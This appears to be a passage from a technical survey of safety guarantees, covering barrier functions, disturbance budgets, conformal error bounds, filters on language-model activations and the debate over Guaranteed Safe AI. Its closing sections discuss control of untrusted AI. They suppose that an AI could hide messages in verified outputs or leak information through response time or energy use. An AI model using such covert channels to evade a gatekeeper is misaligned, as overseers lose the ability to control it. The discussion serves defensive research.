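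For safety, Lutkus and colleagues use a definition that exposes this problem: a value of z is safe only if the encoder maps no unsafe state to it. With the encoder that ignores the cart's position, every z corresponds to at least one state in which the cart has left the track, so the safe set is empty and the proof cannot start. A barrier function h in the small model also needs a margin, because it makes the set h ≥ −Lγ_z/α forward invariant instead of h ≥ 0, and this larger set must still be safe.

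### A budget for the whole disturbance

A bound on the size of each disturbance has to cover the worst gust, and the proof then assumes that this gust never stops. We can also limit the total. Suppose V(x+) ≤ ρV(x) + |w|, and the sizes of all disturbances together add up to at most D. Since each contribution can only shrink after it enters,

V(x_t) ≤ ρᵗV(x₀) + D.

If the room starts on target and the total disturbance is limited to D = 3 degrees, the error never exceeds 3 degrees, even if all the disturbance occurs in one minute. If the limit were instead 3 degrees per minute, the error could be up to 6 degrees.

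*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) builds a safety filter on this idea. For each state, it considers the total effort a disturbance would need to cause failure while a fixed fallback policy is in control. In the room, suppose the fallback policy halves the error at each step and failure is an error of 5 degrees. From 4 degrees off target, the smallest total effort that causes failure is a single push of 3 degrees, since the policy would otherwise reduce the error to 2. From the target itself, failure takes a push of 5 degrees.

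If the least effort from a state is at least D, then by definition no disturbance with a total below D can cause failure under the fallback. The filter lets any other policy act while the least effort is above D and switches to the fallback otherwise. If a disturbance with a total below D still caused failure, there would have been a last moment when the least effort was exactly D. The fallback would have been in control from then on, so a total below D would have caused failure under the fallback, which contradicts the definition.

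This proof assumes continuous time. In discrete time, the other policy could take the room from 3.9 degrees to 4.9 in a single step, and the fallback would take over only when a push of 2.55 degrees is enough to cause failure. The filter would have to check the next state before allowing an action. A finite disturbance budget also cannot describe a wind that never stops, because the wind's total effect eventually exceeds any such budget.

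So and colleagues simulated a slow robot crossing a crowd of five faster agents while an adversary briefly pushed some of them towards it. Filters that assumed a small limit on each push protected the robot too little, and those that assumed a large limit kept it from making progress. The effort-based filter offered a better trade-off between collisions and completed crossings than any of these filters. It also did best when a real four-legged robot had to avoid a small drone that kept turning towards it.

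These filters used a learned estimate of the least effort needed to cause failure, while the theorems concern the exact value. The estimate comes from an adversary trained with reinforcement learning to cause failure with as little effort as possible. If the adversary misses a low-effort attack, the state looks safer than it is, so imperfect training tends to overestimate safety. The guarantees do not automatically extend to the learned certificate, as So and colleagues acknowledge.

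### When the controller has only an estimate of the state

A robot that can measure its position but not its speed has to estimate the speed. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, bound the estimation error with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no model of how the errors arise:

1. Run the system M times with extra sensors or in a simulator, so that the true state is known.
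2. For each run, record the largest estimation error at any sampling time.
3. Sort these M numbers and take the one in position (M + 1)(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the acceptable probability of a larger error.

With 500 runs and p = 0.05, the bound is the 476th smallest of the runs' largest errors. If a new run comes from the same process as the others, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so it is no larger than the bound with probability at least 476/501, or about 95%. In the paper's example, the bound is 0.0742.

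The method uses this bound on the estimation error twice. First, the controller keeps the estimate far enough from every obstacle that all states within the error bound are safe. Second, because the error also disturbs the estimate's motion, a known gain converts the error bound into a bound on this disturbance, and a worst-case barrier method uses that to keep the estimate safe. In simulation, a vehicle passed between obstacles using only noisy position readings and was safe more often than the nominal 95%.

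The 95% probability applies to all moments of a five-second run together, which is stronger than 95% at each moment separately, but it doesn't cover longer runs. Over 100 independent runs, each with a 5% chance of exceeding the error bound, at least one will almost certainly exceed it. The 95% is also an average over all runs, so the probability could be lower from a particular difficult start. Finally, it is an average over possible sets of calibration data. For one particular set of 500 runs, the true coverage is typically within about a percentage point of 95%, above or below.

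Most importantly, new runs must resemble the calibration runs for the error bound to hold. Jahanshahi and Chen drew the disturbances at random between −0.1 and 0.1 in each direction, so pushes in opposite directions largely cancelled. Their estimator updates its speed estimate from the controller's commands alone and never corrects it. A steady push of 0.1 in one direction stays within the disturbance bound, but after five seconds it makes the estimated speed wrong by 0.5, almost seven times the calibrated error bound.

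Changing the policy during learning can cause the same mismatch, because the new policy takes the system to new states and may produce larger errors. Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the bound stops changing. In their example the policy cannot affect the error, because the same command enters both the vehicle and the estimator and cancels out of the error.

### Barrier functions for language models

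Several groups have applied barrier functions to language models, for which there are no laws of motion to start from. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the system is the network itself. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector that changes from layer to layer. The parts of the control problem are:

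- **State:** the vectors of all tokens. Time is depth in the network, so the state moves through the layers, not along the text.
- **Action:** a push on the vector of the first token.
- **Safe set:** all states in which a toxicity score, computed from the last token's vector, is at most a threshold.
- **Disturbance:** an error of limited size in the push.

Let h be the threshold minus the score. An earlier filter keeps h from becoming negative but lets it come arbitrarily close to 0. Singh and colleagues use a function that grows without limit as h falls towards a margin, here 0.1. Their filter raises h whenever it is below a target of 0.3, and they prove that h never drops below 0.3 or its starting value, whichever is smaller. The proof treats depth as continuous and allows pushes of any strength. It also requires that the push can influence the score at every state the system visits, and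 that h is not falling too fast at the start.

They tested both filters on a network with two tokens, each a point on a circle, in 150 runs without disturbances and 40 runs for each size of disturbance:

| | Earlier filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the lowest h in a run | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Crossed the threshold, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
| Crossed the threshold, disturbance up to 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
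| Crossed the threshold, disturbance up to 0.2 | 78% | 65% |
| Average strength of the push | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The new filter keeps more distance but pushes 56 times as hard. In 1.3% of the undisturbed runs, h still fell below the margin of 0.1, even though the theorem rules this out. The program updates the push only at intervals, so the state can cross the margin between updates. Singh and colleagues consider this a plausible cause but have not tested shorter intervals. A real language model would face the same difficulty because it has separate layers.

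The experiment contains no text. It defines the "toxicity" of a state as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the last token's point and a fixed safe direction, so with a threshold of 0.5, a state is "safe" if the angle is at most 60 degrees. In a real application, a trained classifier would supply the score, and a safe value would prove only that this classifier gave the vector a low score. Whether a reader would find the text harmless depends on the classifier's accuracy, and a filter that pushes the state towards low scores may push it to where the classifier is wrong.

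Singh and colleagues allow for one kind of error in the score. Their method needs a smooth classifier, and if the smooth version differs from the original by at most η everywhere, a margin larger than η ensures that the guarantee also holds for the original. There is no comparable bound on the gap between a toxicity score and actual harm. They write that they make no claims about deployed language models.

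### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this style of proof to advanced AI in general. It argues that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do, because tests can miss serious failures. The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

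In a control problem, these correspond to f(x, w), the safe set and the kind of verifier that checks V. Dalrymple and colleagues give keeping a robot or drone in a safe region as an example of a specification that engineers write routinely. They rank more ambitious versions on scales. On the scale for world models, level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a proven simplification of the laws of physics.

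They allow a bounded reward as a specification but not an unbounded one. It must be possible to satisfy the specification completely, so that the AI has no reason to keep seeking more reward. The bounded reward discussed earlier caused a problem because the optimal policy stopped controlling distant states to save control effort. A specification avoids this if the verifier treats it as a condition to meet rather than as one term in a sum.

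If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps would require showing that ε is at most about 0.00001.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, just as a worst-case proof must hold for every allowed disturbance w. They also expect the specification to be difficult. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it.

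### Can a world model be true and still useful?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of rules from which to derive safety proofs, and that nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. On this view, a proof about a simplified model does not guarantee what will happen in the world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified that its software would run as designed but not that the spacecraft would land.

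Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that an AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an AI can do harm with a model that predicts the results of one plan, while a safety proof needs a model that covers everything that could happen. People may also be unable to audit the AI's model, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that accuracy and interpretability may conflict where human behaviour is involved.

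Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, gives a better answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), where she argues that a world model does not have to be exact. It can include an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature, and a proof that uses only this limit is valid whenever the limit holds. Disturbance bounds in control theory work the same way and don't require complete data about starting conditions.

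The disagreement is therefore about whether limits can be both true and narrow enough to be useful. "Disturbances change the room's temperature by at most 50 degrees a minute" is certainly true, but it gives an ultimate bound of 100 degrees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted and declined co-authorship, wrote in a comment on Ammann's article that it is "risible" to claim that useful limits are feasible. Ammann gives a table-tennis robot trained in simulation as an example of a good simplified model, but notes that the model has no certified error bound.

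Ammann also proposes monitoring the real system and switching to a cautious backup when the data depart from the model. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but replies that it would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This objection is weak, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks the model. Timing is a more serious difficulty, because the monitor has to react while the backup can still recover the system, and a single step may take the system past that point.

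One design that Ammann describes handles this by verifying only recoverability. An untrusted controller may act as long as a backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the untrusted controller's next steps. The proof then has to cover only a step or two, which also answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees would hold only for short periods. The backup needs its own proven region, as in Osinenko and colleagues' method, and the design cannot protect against irreversible harm.

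### Checking the output instead of the AI

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that nobody can prove much about the billions of numbers inside a large neural network. Ammann and Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, largely agree. They would leave the network unverified and put a gatekeeper between it and the world. The AI must supply a proof that its solution meets the specification, and the gatekeeper checks the proof before letting the solution through. A safety filter treats an untrusted policy the same way.

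A clever AI might still hide a message to its readers in a solution that passes. Ammann would therefore also require a proof that no other solution is correct. The AI could then only give the solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. A reader pointed out that the AI's response time or energy use could convey more, so a proof would have to cover these as well.

This approach works only where somebody can write the specification. Ammann considers it unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that science understands well. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates justify the approach by the dangers of advanced AI in general but defend its feasibility with examples from such closed domains. Ammann answers the charge of narrowness by arguing that many separate applications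 could together provide broad coverage, and that securing software, power and water would limit the damage a hostile AI could do.

The two sides also disagreed about machines that synthesise DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen. Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk that proving sequences harmless would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that the proposal never required such a proof. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would only check that a requested sequence is on it. An engineer could prove that this check works, but safety would still depend on the board judging correctly which sequences are harmless.
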